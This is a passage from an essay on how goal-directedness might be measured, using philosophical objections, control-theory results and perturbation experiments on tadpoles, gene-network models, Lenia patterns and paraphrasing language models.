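Many moths fly fairly straight until they hear a hunting bat, and then they loop and dive erratically. If someone plays the same recorded bat call to a moth ten times, the moth will probably end up in ten different places. A bat could intercept the moth more easily if the moth always took the same escape route, so the variation helps the moth survive.

In game theory, a player who chooses among moves at random, with fixed probabilities, is using a mixed strategy. Suppose a soccer player taking a penalty kick scores 90 percent of the time if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and 50 percent if the goalkeeper dives the right way. The chances of scoring are then:

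| Kicker's strategy | Goalkeeper always dives left | Goalkeeper always dives right | Goalkeeper dives to the side the kicker uses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shoot left | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Choose a side by tossing a coin | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Against a goalkeeper who studies past kicks, a penalty kicker does best by tossing a coin to choose a side. The direction of the ball then has 1 bit of entropy, the most possible with two sides, so an experimenter who records directions will find no convergence. The chance of scoring, however, is 70 percent whatever the goalkeeper does.

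The experimenter has to watch many kicks to see this kind of convergence, because a single kick either goes in or doesn't. Even then, finding the variable that converges doesn't reveal whether the kicker cares about it, since a kicker who had no interest in the score and chose sides out of boredom would get the same 70 percent.

### Goals never reached

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised what he called the difficulty of goal-failure. Braithwaite and others had identified a system's goal by the outcome that such systems reach in various circumstances. This method misses goals that systems rarely or never reach. Okasha gives the example of a salmon swimming toward the stream where it hatched, after the stream has dried up.

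The overshooting machine is one of the easier cases because it crosses its target on every swing, so an observer can work out where the target is even though the machine never settles there. The salmon is a harder case because it never gets near its stream.

Scheffler's other objection was the difficulty of multiple goals. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The cat could be waiting for a mouse, but it would have behaved the same way so far if it were waiting for a bird.

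The natural reply is to ask what would have happened in other circumstances. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it. This is already how the convergence test works, because an experimenter can release a mouse and watch. But Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, shows that definitions of this form run into trouble, much as they do for dispositions such as fragility:

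- The cat's owner might offer it some salmon at the moment the mouse appears. The cat would lose interest in the mouse, although it had been waiting for one.
- We could require that the cat's psychology stay the same, but something outside the animal can interfere too. Tugby imagines a bird of prey that always wounds its prey instead of killing it, because the prey casts disorienting shadows. The bird's behavior would suggest that wounding was its goal.
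- As Scheffler pointed out, the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared. So the definition gives the cat goals that its crouching had nothing to do with.

A further condition, that there must be no obstacles, would be hard to spell out. A list of every possible obstacle would never end, and if an obstacle is just anything that prevents the outcome, the definition only means that the cat will catch the mouse unless something stops it. Tugby suggests taking seriously the idea that goal-directedness is a real property that explains what a system would do, instead of consisting in what it would do.

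A more modest proposal, made by some philosophers, is that a thing has a disposition if it would show the relevant behavior in a suitable proportion of cases. For goals, this is close to basin stability, the fraction of perturbations from which a system returns. If the owner turns up with salmon in one trial out of 100, the cat still goes after the mouse in the other 99. But if the owner turns up in every trial, it never does, so the result depends on which trials the experimenter counts.

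### Choosing what to measure

Outcomes that scatter in one variable often converge in another. The moth ends up in different places but usually survives. The cat ends up fed whether it finds a mouse or a bowl of cream. The obvious way to repair the test is to measure convergence in whatever the system aims at.

The problem with this repair is that some variable converges in every system. Given any set of outcomes, we can define a variable that has the same value for all of them. The trivial case is a constant, such as a variable that equals 7 whatever happens. A slightly less trivial one is whether x is positive. Under the rule with a = 1.5, x stays positive forever in every run that starts positive.

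Flint's billiard table shows how much depends on the choice. He found no dimension at all along which the table is robust. But if the balls roll on an ordinary table, friction brings every one of them to rest, however hard someone hits them and whatever anyone does to them along the way. Sixteen balls have 64 coordinates, since each has two for its position and two for its velocity. Half of these scatter, and the other half all fall to zero. (This ignores spin, which also dies out, and pockets.)

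If the table's state includes the balls' velocities as well as their positions, the table is an optimizing system by Flint's definition. Its target set is all the states in which nothing moves, a vanishingly small part of all possible combinations of position and velocity. This set includes many different arrangements of balls, just as Flint's target set for the tree includes every arrangement of branches that a full-sized tree can have. His verdict on the table depended on his choice to consider only positions.

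The test is empty unless something fixes the variable before the experimenter sees the results. The designer's intention could do this, but philosophers who hope to explain goals in terms of behavior can't use it, because an intention is already a kind of goal. The intention can also differ from what the system is organized to do. Tugby cites a remark by Rosenblueth and Wiener that someone might design a weapon that turns out, against the designer's wishes, to be organized to kill innocent people.

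Benefit to the organism is another candidate, but it may pick out the wrong variable. Some freshwater plankton move up and down over the day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the actual benefit is more likely something like avoiding predators. Either way, an experimenter can use an artificial light to separate light level from benefit. If the plankton follow the light even when this brings them no benefit, they are regulating light.

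Measuring against a baseline also helps rule out constants. The value 7 would have been the same without any controller, so Bostock's ratio is zero divided by zero, which isn't evidence of control. Powers's test also requires the experimenter to find what senses the variable. But neither method covers an investor with no fixed target, or a salmon whose stream no longer exists.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts decisions

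Another approach is to ask which goal best predicts what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse notices where the cheese is and goes one way or the other. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. To find out how goal-directed it is toward getting cheese, we do the following:

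1. Choose a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random way of behaving that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how successful it is.
3. Pick whichever of these predicts the mouse's decisions best. Here it is going toward the cheese with probability 0.8.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of random guessing.

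In symbols,

MEG = average of [ln p − ln(1/n)]

where p is the probability that the best prediction gave to the decision the mouse actually made, and n is the number of options. For this mouse the average of ln p is −0.50, and ln(1/2) is −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. The possible scores range from 0 to 0.69:

| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80 percent of the time | 0.19 |
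| Half the time | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that never goes toward the cheese gets the top score because its behavior is as unlikely to be an accident as that of a mouse that always does. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

MEG doesn't need a target set, so it can handle a goal of getting more of something. It also gives a better answer in one case where convergence misleads. If a black hole will swallow a mouse whichever way it goes, all runs end in the same place, but MEG is zero because the mouse's decisions make no difference.

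MEG does worse on deliberate randomness. Any system that chooses among its options with equal probability gets a MEG score of zero for every utility function. That includes the penalty kicker who tosses a coin, even though tossing a coin is the best way to score a goal.

The score again depends heavily on the choice of variable. The mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 if the target variable is whether it gets the cheese, but zero if the variable is which end of the corridor it reaches, because it goes left half the time and no preference for one end predicts its direction better than chance. The equivalent of the constant here is a utility function that rewards a system for doing exactly what it does, which we can invent for any system that always does the same thing in the same situation. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over variables that exclude the system's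 own actions. They remark that it wouldn't be very insightful to score a language model on its goal-directedness toward the text it produces.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" reports tests of MEG on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top, and wind that sometimes blew the agent toward the cliff. The agent's score fell toward zero as its moves became more random. The score for the true goal also fell when the task was made easier by enlarging the goal region from one square to as many as four along each edge, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the score stayed high when a program searched for the utility function that best fit the agent's behavior. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the best-fitting function valued only those, a narrower goal than the one the agent had been optimizing.

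MEG also covers only the situations a system gets into, so two nearly identical agents can score very differently if a different first move takes them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest separating true goals from spurious ones by intervening and seeing which goal still predicts the behavior. That would bring back something like the convergence test, with predictive accuracy in place of the outcome variable.

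### Whether any measure is objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

In some of their examples, the goal is out of reach. If there is no cheese in the corridor, every way of behaving is equally good at getting it, so we can't tell a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random. The same is true of a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They think researchers could deal with such cases by measuring what a system can do separately from what it tries to do.

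Their more serious objection is about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. We can add another condition to any goal and ask whether the system was aiming at the more specific version.

An experimenter can settle some of these questions by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse first. Some finer versions will always be untested, but this is true of other scientific hypotheses too. Physicists can find out how fast things fall even though infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements.

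Okasha argues that a system's behavior falls far short of settling what its goal is. He thinks the best hope for treating goal-directedness as an objective feature of the world is an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behavior. This would explain the salmon and the cat, which could have the same inner states even if the stream or the mouse didn't exist. He admits it is unclear whether the idea works for processes such as a tadpole's growth into a frog.

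Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining a system's internals will reveal its goal either. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, so its internals wouldn't fully specify its goal. They also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but these did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, though they allow that the failure may be due to the programs they used. The result is weak evidence about goals in any case, because the networks only sorted data points into classes and didn't steer anything.

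Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion seems right if the question is what a system's one true goal is, but too strong as a claim about convergence or MEG once someone has stated the variables. Whether a push changes where the billiard balls stop doesn't depend on who is watching, just as a train's speed is objective once we say what it is relative to. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend that researchers study simulations, where they can observe features such as persistence without assuming any goals. But a system persists toward one outcome and not another, so whoever runs the simulation still has to choose which outcomes to track.

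### Good controllers amplify some disturbances

Even with the right variable, a good controller will amplify some disturbances. Powers's formula gives the remaining fraction of a steady disturbance as 1/(1 − G), where G is negative for stabilizing feedback. Control engineers usually write this as 1/(1 + L), where L = −G is the loop gain. When L is 9, a tenth of a steady disturbance remains.

Real controllers also take time to respond. Suppose a heater with a loop gain of 9 affects the room through two stages, such as a radiator and then the air, and each takes about a minute to catch up with the one before. The outside temperature rises and falls in a regular cycle. Compared with a heater whose output is frozen, the swings in the room's temperature are:

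| Length of one cycle | Size of the swings, compared with a frozen heater |
|---|---|
| Very long | 0.10 |
| 10 minutes | 0.14 |
| 5 minutes | 0.29 |
| 2 minutes | 1.73 |
| 1 minute | 1.26 |
| 30 seconds | 1.06 |

With a two-minute cycle, the heater's correction arrives nearly half a cycle late. By then the disturbance has reversed, so the correction adds to it.

Better engineering can move this amplification around but can't remove it. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, published the underlying result in 1945. If S(ω) is the fraction of a disturbance that remains when it oscillates at frequency ω, then

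∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero up. The logarithm is negative where the controller suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas have to cancel. A designer can put the amplification at frequencies where few disturbances occur, or spread it thinly over a wide range.

The result holds under these conditions:

- The controller and the thing it controls are linear and don't change over time. A thermostat that is only ever on or off isn't linear, so the result doesn't strictly apply to it.
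- The system is stable with the feedback connected.
- It would also be stable without the feedback. If it wouldn't, as with a broom balanced on someone's hand, the integral is greater than zero, and amplification has to outweigh suppression.
- At high frequencies, the loop gain falls at least as fast as 1/ω². If the heater had only one stage of delay, the gain would fall as 1/ω. The integral would then be negative, and the heater could reduce disturbances at every frequency. With a two-minute cycle, the swings would be 0.31 of their size with a frozen heater.

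An experimenter who tested the two-stage heater only with two-minute cycles would find an Op of −0.55 nats and classify the heater as an amplifier. With a steady disturbance, its Op is 2.30 nats. Two rooms with this heater and different starting temperatures would still converge, because the heater amplifies only ongoing disturbances.

### Testing the goal setting as well

Controllers also have an input to which they are supposed to be sensitive. Let g be a thermostat's setting, and suppose that each step removes half the error:

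next x = 0.5x + 0.5g

After five steps, a one-degree difference in the starting temperature changes the outcome by 0.03 degrees, while a one-degree difference in the setting changes it by 0.97 degrees. With more steps, the first effect keeps shrinking and the second approaches one degree.

A tiny physical change can alter a system's setting. If a digital thermostat stores 20 degrees as the binary number 10100, flipping one digit gives 11100, or 28, so a small electric charge in one memory cell can warm the room by 8 degrees. Retargetability, the ease with which a small change gives a system a new target, is therefore a form of amplification. If an experimenter treats changes to the memory cell as ordinary perturbations, a retargetable system will look less stable than one that can't be retargeted.

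This suggests a test with two parts. First, disturbances should have little effect on the outcome, but changing the goal setting should change the outcome. Second, after the setting changes, disturbances should affect the new outcome as little as they affected the old one.

| System and outcome | Do disturbances change the outcome? | Can a small change produce a new, equally stable outcome? |
|---|---|---|
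| Thermostat, room temperature | Hardly | Yes |
| Billiard table, final positions | Yes, a lot | No, the new arrangement is as fragile as the old one |
| Billiard table, final speeds | No | No, the balls always stop |
| Black hole, location of nearby matter | Hardly | No |
| Tree, size and shape of leaves | Hardly | Only if the change reaches all its cells |
| A constant | No | No |

The test also helps identify the outcome variable. The experimenter can turn the dial, see which variable moves to a new value, and check whether it stays there. A constant never changes, and no small adjustment will make the billiard balls settle at a speed of one meter per second.

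Psychologists have a method for animals that is similar to turning a dial. Okasha describes a criterion from Anthony Dickinson, who studied rats that press a lever for food. The experimenter uses conditioning to make the food unattractive to the rat. If the rat keeps pressing the lever, the behavior is only a habit. If it stops, it was pressing the lever to get the food.

The same method could identify what Scheffler's cat is waiting for without a mouse ever appearing. If someone conditioned the cat to dislike mice but not cream, and it then stopped crouching at mouseholes, it had probably been waiting for a mouse. The method could also distinguish a penalty kicker who is trying to score from a bored one who is indifferent to the score. The experimenter could make goals worthless and see who stops aiming inside the posts. Offering both kickers a large sum to miss would be a worse test, because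 both might respond to the money.

The second part of the test also has errors. It may exclude a tree, which grows toward full size despite injuries but is hard to retarget. It may also include the marble in a bowl. Tilting the bowl slightly gives the marble a new resting place to which it returns just as reliably, so the tilt could be mistaken for a setting that specifies the marble's goal.

The marble still differs from the thermostat, because it can become more sensitive to its setting, the tilt of the bowl, only by becoming equally more sensitive to disturbances. Suppose the bottom of the bowl curves like part of a sphere with a radius of 1 meter. Tilting the bowl by 0.01 radians, or about half a degree, moves the marble's resting place by 1 centimeter, and so does a steady sideways push equal to 1 percent of the marble's weight. In a flatter bowl with a radius of 10 meters, each moves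 it by 10 centimeters.

In a feedback controller, the two sensitivities move in opposite directions. With a loop gain of L, a steady disturbance keeps 1/(1 + L) of its effect, and a change to the setting has L/(1 + L) of its full effect:

| Loop gain | Effect of a one-degree disturbance | Effect of a one-degree change to the setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

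### Whether robustness and retargetability conflict

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar suspect that retargetability may make a pattern less robust, because its surroundings might cause the change that retargets it. For example, their Turing machine can't be robust in surroundings that might write on its tape. They avoid this problem in their examples by considering only surroundings that don't interfere with the pattern. They leave open how far the trade-off extends.

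The table of loop gains covers only disturbances to the room, so it doesn't contradict them even though a higher gain improves both columns. A sensor that reads one degree too low has the same effect as turning the thermostat's dial up by one degree. The room ends up 0.9 degrees too warm with a loop gain of 9, and 0.99 degrees too warm with a gain of 99. The conflict is therefore real for any disturbance that reaches the setting or the sensor, and a stronger controller makes it slightly worse.

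One remedy is to keep several copies of the setting. Suppose a thermostat stores three copies and uses the value that most of them hold, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are corrupted that year is about 0.03 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single copy. But anyone who wants to change the setting has to change two copies instead of one. The tree is an extreme case of both the protection and the difficulty of making changes, because it has a copy of its DNA in every cell.

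The trade-off is weaker if the change that retargets the system is small but unlikely to happen by chance. If the thermostat accepts a new setting only after someone enters a 20-digit binary code, a random sequence has less than one chance in a million of working. The owner can still change the setting in a few seconds, but so can anyone else who learns the code.

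## Perturbation experiments on embryos, gene networks, simulated organisms and language models

In his tracking experiments, Powers could calculate how far the bar would have moved if nobody had opposed the disturbance, and he could cover the bar and see control disappear. Both tests are harder with an embryo, a gene network or a pattern on a grid, because nobody knows beforehand which part, if any, is steering. Researchers have disturbed all of these and compared the outcomes. Others have found language models settling into stable cycles that nobody had asked for.

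### Tadpoles with misplaced facial organs

Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin of Tufts University tested whether frog embryos build their faces by a fixed set of cell movements, in which case an eye that started too far back would end up too far back. They injected messenger RNA into one cell of two-cell embryos, which made one side of the face develop abnormally. They then followed the positions of 32 landmarks on the tadpoles' heads, according to *Study shows developing organisms can identify and fix abnormalities* (2012), the university's account of the work. At 9 to 23 days, the tadpole in their photographs had a flattened gill arch, a deformed jaw and a misplaced eye, all on the right side. By 131 to 170 days, the arch had curved, the jaw was U-shaped and the eye was level with the other one. Across the tadpoles, jaws and gill arches recovered best, while eyes and noses varied.

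Tadpoles' faces normally change shape a little as they grow, but the displaced organs moved much farther than usual. Levin's later review *Bioelectric networks* emphasizes that the organs took new paths and covered different distances, as needed, to produce a normal face. This is weaker evidence of targeting than it sounds, because a marble released higher up the side of a bowl also travels farther, by a different path, and stops at the same place.

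In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019) tried four other ways of disturbing the face. They scored the cartilage of 15 to 33 tadpoles per group at each stage, in two to four repetitions. Tadpoles start to feed at stage 45 and have hind-leg buds by stage 49.

| Treatment | What the researchers counted | Stage 45 | Stage 49 |
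|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors | Severe defects | Over 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | Severe defects | 24% | 12% |
| A molecule that hinders cartilage formation | Any noticeable defect | About 80% | 43% |
| ICI 118,551, a drug that acts on adrenaline receptors | Severe defects | 90–98% | 90–98% |
| None | Moderate or severe defects | At most 10% | At most 10% |

The ICI 118,551 tadpoles were often missing pieces of cartilage and didn't grow them later. The researchers concluded that tadpoles at these stages can reshape cartilage but can't make it from scratch.

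Severe defects could also become rarer if the worst-affected tadpoles died. Staining the cartilage requires killing the tadpole, so different tadpoles were counted at stages 45 and 49. But most tadpoles exposed to ICI 118,551 still had severe defects at stage 49, so such defects are not always fatal by then. Pinet and colleagues also followed individual tadpoles exposed to thioridazine, and most of those with misshapen eyes had normal ones by stage 50.

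Growth might account for some of the improvement too. In the thioridazine group, the angle between the nostrils and the midline was off by more than 10 degrees at stage 45 and by less than 3 degrees at stage 49. If a nostril stayed the same distance out of place while the head tripled in size, a 10-degree error would shrink to about 3.4 degrees without any correction of its position.

However, growth should dilute such errors whatever their cause, and some errors got worse. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin, 2025) compared thioridazine with ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. Tadpoles given thioridazine again recovered most of their normal shape. In the ivermectin group, the mouth narrowed between stages 45 and 49, the defect in one jaw cartilage worsened in every tadpole, and eyes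 that had looked normal became misshapen. Researchers had previously assumed that tadpoles could at least begin to correct any defect short of a missing structure.

Jones and colleagues call a feature corrected when it no longer differs significantly from the same feature in untreated tadpoles. This can mislead, because significance depends on how much the tadpoles vary as well as on how far apart the groups are. In the 2019 experiments, the ethanol group's nostril angles did not differ significantly from normal at stage 45 but did at stage 49, although the difference never exceeded 5 degrees. The faces within each group, including the untreated group, had converged by then, so a small difference was significant.

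Untreated tadpoles show what a normal face looks like at each stage, but a baseline for the correction would require a tadpole with a displaced eye and no ability to respond to the displacement. The ivermectin tadpoles come close, but their faces started with a different disturbance.

### Gene networks pushed off course

A gene regulatory network is a set of genes and proteins that raise or lower one another's levels. In *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks*, Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2025) tested 30 published mathematical models of these networks. They use the term broadly to include protein-interaction and metabolic networks. They used the final levels of two molecules as the outcome variable, and choosing different pairs of molecules gave them 432 systems to test.

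An automated search first looked for starting levels that led to as many different end states as possible. It repeatedly picked a target end state, took the earlier run that had come closest to it, and slightly changed that run's starting levels. On average, 290 runs of this search found a wider variety of end states than 900 runs from random starting levels.

The researchers then selected 45 of the 450 runs for each system and repeated them with disturbances. They added random noise to the levels every few seconds, suddenly shifted the levels by 5 to 15 percent of the extent of the undisturbed path, or placed barriers across that path. They tried 18 settings three times each, which produced 54 disturbed versions of every selected run and more than a million in total.

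They scored each disturbed run by measuring the distance between its endpoint and that of the undisturbed run with the same start, then dividing by the extent of the undisturbed path. They describe the typical score as relatively low. One system followed a complicated, looping path and still returned to it after several pushes. Another did the same after meeting barriers. A third, once pushed, tended to continue on a path parallel to the old one, much as a satellite does.

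The third system shows why a low score is weak evidence of convergence. A system that keeps the whole effect of a 10 percent push still scores only about 0.1. To show contraction, the researchers would have to divide the final displacement by the size of the push, as Powers compared a bar's observed movement with its expected movement.

The search also found that many of the systems reach a wide range of end states from different starts, which Etcheverry and colleagues call versatility. A push partway through a run is usually equivalent to a different start, so a system whose end state varies widely with its start can't also be robust to every push. These systems could do well on both versatility and robustness because the starting levels ranged from a twentieth of the lowest normal value to 20 times the highest, whereas the pushes were small.

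Before the tests, the researchers also removed systems in which more than 10 of 50 trial runs failed to settle, kept oscillating or gave invalid results. Removing them makes sense if the outcome is an endpoint, but it means we can't infer from the survey how common convergence is among gene networks.

The researchers generated 300 random networks of similar size and connectivity, but compared them with the biological networks only on versatility. The random networks scored below 0.026, while the averages for different classes of organisms ranged from 0.117 to 0.238. Part of this difference arose because the researchers had kept only biological systems with more than a handful of end states, a condition none of the random networks met. Nobody tested whether random networks are more sensitive to perturbations, so the biological networks' low sensitivity scores may have nothing to do with evolution.

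In one model of a signaling pathway involved in cancer, six of the ten most robust end states lay in a region associated with tumors. A 100-second sequence of changes to a single protein moved the system from all six toward a healthier region, even with noise, pushes and barriers. This could be useful for designing treatments, but it isn't retargeting in Flint's sense because it changes the network's state and not the network itself.

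### Lenia patterns near the edge of their basins

Cool and colleagues disturbed four Lenia patterns by making parts of the grid blind, so that nearby cells updated using only their remaining neighbors. In one experiment, they started each pattern in the middle of ten environments with blind regions, facing each of 360 directions, for a total of 14,400 runs of up to 2,000 steps. In the other, they placed a blind patch of 3 by 3 cells at every position on a pattern's body in turn.

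The outcome was whether the pattern recovered its form. The researchers judged this by sorting the values of its active cells from highest to lowest and comparing the list with lists from 5,400 snapshots of the same pattern undisturbed. The comparison ignores how the cells are arranged, so the same cells scattered at random would count as a perfect recovery. The researchers still found that it reliably distinguished recovery from death, uncontrolled growth and transformation into something else.

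| Pattern | Effect of a small patch on the body | Behavior around larger blind regions |
|---|---|---|
| O2u | Lethal at the center of the front edge and in the core, with large turns from patches just ahead of these | Turns away, and survives longest on average |
| K4s | Lethal in a few places, with a sharp threshold between slight turns and reversals | Follows the edge or comes back the way it came |
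| K6s | Never lethal, though some patches cause transformation or uncontrolled growth | Often follows the edge |
| S1s | Lethal along most of the front | Usually dies |

Patches that caused large turns lay next to patches that destroyed the pattern. Large turns happened only when the pattern recovered slowly and became badly distorted on the way, though many other slow, distorted recoveries hardly changed its heading. Cool and colleagues infer that the patches that caused large turns pushed the pattern close to the edge of its basin of attraction.

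A passive attractor can produce much of this behavior. Tedrake's one-variable system also takes longer to recover when it starts closer to the edge of its basin, and a disturbed marble in a ring-shaped gutter can come to rest at a different point along the ring. However, three of the Lenia patterns tended to move away from whatever disturbed them, which neither of these passive systems tends to do.

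Still, the turns could come from a simple reflex, in which a patch on one side of a pattern makes it turn toward the other. O2u turned away better when it met a blind region at an angle than when it met one head-on, which would be expected if uneven conditions on its two sides rotate it. That would make it more like the leaf in the wind than the sailor in the comparison by Busseniers and colleagues. K4s is a partial exception, because after some head-on encounters it collapsed into an oscillating shape and then re-emerged traveling in the opposite direction.

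The undisturbed snapshots show what a normal pattern looks like, but not what would happen if the pattern couldn't respond. S1s is a useful comparison because it can travel in any direction just as freely but seldom turns away in time. However, it also has a different shape and follows a different rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate what makes the others turn.

### Language models that paraphrase their own output

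Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that a language model that keeps paraphrasing its own output soon starts alternating between two wordings, even though there are many ways to reword a sentence. They gave eight models, all released in 2024, a text to paraphrase, fed each paraphrase back in, and repeated this for 15 rounds. They used 1,000 English sentences and 300 paragraphs, and tested some of the models on 400 Chinese sentences.

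The score is 1 minus the average difference between each text and the one two rounds earlier, measured roughly as the share of characters that would have to change. On English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A single ordinary paraphrase differs from its source by 0.68, which would give a score of 0.32.

The researchers then tried to break the cycles:

| Change | Score for paragraphs |
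|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| A prompt demanding more variety in grammar and syntax | 0.67 |
| None, in the editing experiment | 0.77 |
| Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text after every round | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting material in 5% of the text | 0.66 |
| Swapping words in 5% of the text | 0.62 |

The alternation also persisted when the experimenters switched at random among four prompts, rotated among four models, or made word choice more random. With still more randomness, the models produced nonsense.

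The models could produce these results without aiming for a particular wording. The researchers sampled ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one. Suppose A and B are the two most probable ways to phrase something. A paraphrase of A has to differ from A, so the model produces B, and when it paraphrases B it returns to A. Wang and colleagues found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, such as translating back and forth. When they also showed a model the text before the current one and required its output to differ from both, the cycle grew to three texts, as this explanation would predict.

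The scores also don't show that disturbed runs return to the same place. They compare each text with an earlier one from the same run, so if an edit knocked a run out of one cycle and into another, the score would hardly change. To test convergence, someone would have to start two runs from the same text, edit one of them, and compare the two after the same number of rounds. (They might be in the same cycle but one step apart, so the experimenter should compare neighboring rounds too.)

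The prompt's one target was to keep the meaning. If someone inserts "not" into a sentence after the fifth round, the model will usually preserve the new meaning from then on, because it receives only the latest text and nothing in the setup retains the old meaning. The wording therefore converges although nobody asked for that, while the meaning the model was supposed to keep is not protected against a disturbance.

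### Which results a marble could match

| Experiment | What a passive attractor could also do | What it would not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Tadpoles | Return from different displacements, and fail to return from some | Changes in gene activity that accompany correction |
| Gene networks | Return to a path after small pushes, or slide around a short barrier | Nothing the tests have shown so far |
| Lenia patterns | Recover slowly near the edge of the basin and end up with a new heading | Turning away from the blind region instead of toward it |
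| Paraphrasing | Settle into a cycle | Nothing the tests have shown so far |

The gene activity in the tadpoles is the best evidence in the table that a system changes its response to suit the disturbance. Two genes for enzymes that break down the material between cells, *mmp1* and *mmp13*, became more active in tadpoles that were correcting their faces. Jones and colleagues found no such increase with ivermectin. This is only a correlation, since nobody has shown that blocking the enzymes stops the correction.

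The experiments also left out some of the most informative disturbances. In the tadpole experiments, the disturbance ended before the correction began, and nobody displaced an organ a second time while it was moving back. The gene-network tests included no steady disturbance, such as a constant extra supply of one molecule. Cold weather is a disturbance of this kind, and it makes the difference between a heated room and an unheated one visible. Cool and colleagues used only one kind of disturbance and one size of patch on the body. None of the studies checked whether changing a supposed goal setting would produce a new outcome that was equally hard to disturb.

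### Experiments that could tell the difference

A direct test in the tadpoles would be to cause the thioridazine defects and then block the two enzymes. If the organs stayed out of place, that would provide a baseline, although blocking an enzyme might just prevent the organs from moving at all.

A better test would investigate what the organs sense as they move into position. Vandenberg and colleagues suggest that each organ senses its distance and angle from a stable reference point, perhaps by exchanging signals with the brain. If that is right, shifting the reference point should change where the organs settle. The experimenter could then displace an organ again and see whether it returned to the new place.

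Levin and Resnik (2026) argue in *Mind Everywhere* that talk of goals is justified when it helps people predict and control a system, and that a large, organized result from a small input is a good sign. One of their examples is a vertebrate leg that regenerated for a year and a half after a 24-hour stimulus. However, a large result from a small trigger may only be amplification, as when a match burns down a forest. To show that the stimulus set a new goal, experimenters would also have to injure the growing leg and find that it still developed into a leg.

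Levin and Resnik's account makes failure harder to interpret. They say that a human embryo has the goal of forming a child even if it spontaneously aborts. By the same reasoning, the ivermectin tadpoles may have had the goal of forming a normal face and failed to reach it. This is plausible, since a salmon can swim toward a stream that has dried up, but it means that evidence for the goal has to come from something other than the shape of the face.

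Tests on simulated systems would be easier. In a gene-network model, an experimenter could use Bostock's method and freeze one molecule at a time. In Lenia, an experimenter could place a harmless blind patch on one side of a pattern and a lethal patch on the other, both close enough to affect it. If the pattern turned away from whichever patch disturbed it more at that moment, even when this took it into the lethal patch, a reflex would be the better explanation.

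With language models, the prompt can serve as the setting. Suppose a model is prompted to rewrite a text in a formal style each round, and someone inserts slang. The next round would probably remove it. If the prompt asks for an informal style instead, the text should become informal and stay that way even if someone occasionally inserts a formal phrase. The style would then pass both parts of the test, since it would withstand disturbances and change with the setting. The two-text cycle might look just as stable, but nobody chose the two texts it alternates between.
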